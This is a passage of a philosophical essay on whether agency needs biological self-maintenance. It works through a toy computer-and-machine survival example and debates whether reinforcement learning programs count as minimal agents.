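Only the bacterium is an agent here. The person with the tremor is an agent at other times, because the definition applies to one particular interaction between a system and its environment. On this account, agency is therefore relative to an interaction, not to an observer.

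According to Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), building the body and acting on the environment are two aspects of the same organisation in the simplest organisms. A program's calculations, by contrast, do not help build the computer it runs on. Moreno concludes in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* that anyone who wants to make artificial agents has to study how biology produced natural ones.

In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) argues that agents also need their own kind of causal explanation. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule but can prompt millions of people to move to another country, whereas physically pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. He concludes that an explanation of the migration has to mention the people's reasons and the forces they generate from within. The energy gap alone is weak evidence for this, because a thermostat's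 small electrical signal can also start a large boiler.

### A computer that depends on its machine

The workshop's program doesn't depend on the machine working. Suppose instead that the machine powers a computer, and the computer controls a robot arm that services the machine. After a breakdown, a battery powers the computer for three more steps. If the machine hasn't recovered by then, the computer shuts down permanently.

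With the policy "service only when broken", all three repairs fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so on average the computer lasts until its 125th breakdown. If the computer never serviced the machine, it would fail to survive a breakdown with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and would last about 1.4 breakdowns on average.

This gives a standard of success that doesn't come from the reward function. A programmer could reverse the rewards, so that broken steps earn 1 and working steps earn 0, and the best policy would then be never to service the machine. The computer would still need the machine to recover within three steps to keep running, because that requirement is part of the transition dynamics, which stay the same when the reward is replaced. That is a good reason to take the biological account seriously as a rival to tests based on reward.

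The account also yields a boundary, but an unusual one. The computer and the machine depend on each other, so both belong to the network, whereas in reinforcement learning the machine would be part of the environment.

This arrangement is less clearly an agent. Its only policy is the switch's simple rule, and we have added only a power cable and a battery. Barandiaran and colleagues require the system as a whole to be involved in regulation, so they could object that one part does all the regulating here. But they admit they don't know what to say about reflexes, which also work more or less independently of the rest of the body.

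Critics have raised the same worry about simpler things, such as a candle flame, which seems to help maintain itself by melting the wax that feeds it. In *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model*, Rider replies to critics such as Justin Garson, who think a related theory by Moreno and others covers too much. Rider treats the theory as a deliberately general model instead of a definition. This may well make the theory defensible as biology, but it weakens the case against Abel and colleagues, because whether a general model suits a particular system depends partly on what we want to use it for.

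### Whether reinforcement learning programs qualify

Barandiaran and colleagues state that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function should not serve as a model of agency. This excludes the standard reinforcement learning program, whose designer supplies the reward. Their account doesn't exclude artificial agents in principle, since the processes in the network need not be chemical. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and uses them to argue that groups and combinations of people and machines can be autonomous agents.

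*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises a May 2026 symposium where the subject came up. Clémence Bergerot tested reinforcement learning against the three conditions and found a rudimentary form of each. But designers specify the program's goals, and the architecture defines its identity. She thought that such systems have agency-like capacities in varying degrees. Barandiaran suggested that current AI systems are better understood as intelligence without agency, because they do not maintain themselves and nothing matters to them. Butlin, however, holds that reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency.

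Jeff Sebo warned the symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whose biology and upbringing also shape them from outside. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a goal must have no outside origin, but it doesn't fully answer Barandiaran and colleagues, who allow that a norm can come from society. They ask whether the system now sustains the norm and whether failing to meet it affects the system. Hunger passes this test whatever its origin, because a person who never eats dies, whereas a Q-learning program keeps running even if it earns no reward.

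They also suggest that habits could be self-maintaining in this sense, even when nothing threatens the body. An ordinary Q-learning program has no such habits, because its estimate for an action doesn't change while the action goes unused. If estimates faded without use, a habit of servicing the machine would last only if the program kept exercising it. Such a program might come closer to meeting the definition, although it would be no better at looking after the machine.

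### Whether the biological account escapes the frame

Defenders of frame-dependence can answer the argument about an endless series of observers by saying that a frame needs no observer. The passenger has a speed relative to the train even if nobody measures it, and a system can pass or fail a stated test even if nobody applies it. The people who propose tests are presumably agents, but their tests don't require us to settle first where those people's own boundaries lie.

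They can also point out that the biological account involves choices of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller can often choose whether to describe something as a change in the conditions of an interaction or as part of the interaction itself. Their second condition depends on this distinction. People who share the general approach also disagree about how norms arise. A leading version of the theory uses one set of norms for what constitutes an organism and another for how the organism regulates itself. In a paper on malfunction, Barandiaran criticises this version as unnecessarily complicated.

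An analogy from physics suggests how both sides could be partly right. A clock's rate depends on the frame in which we measure it, but each clock has one special frame, the one in which it is at rest. We could read the biological account as claiming that a living system likewise supplies a special frame, through the processes that keep it going. Abel and colleagues could accept that such a frame exists and still ask why we should use it for every question about agency. A biologist studying bacteria has an obvious reason to use it, but someone who wants to predict a chess program doesn't.

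Barandiaran and colleagues describe an ideal definition that would settle the matter in their favour. Given a model with unlabelled variables, it would separate the system from its environment, work out the system's norms and determine whether it is an agent, with no further interpretation. They say their own definition is not yet complete. For the computer with the battery, it picks out the computer and the machine together, but only if the model includes the power supply. If the only states are W and B, the computer and the machine no longer depend on each other in the model, so there is no network to find.
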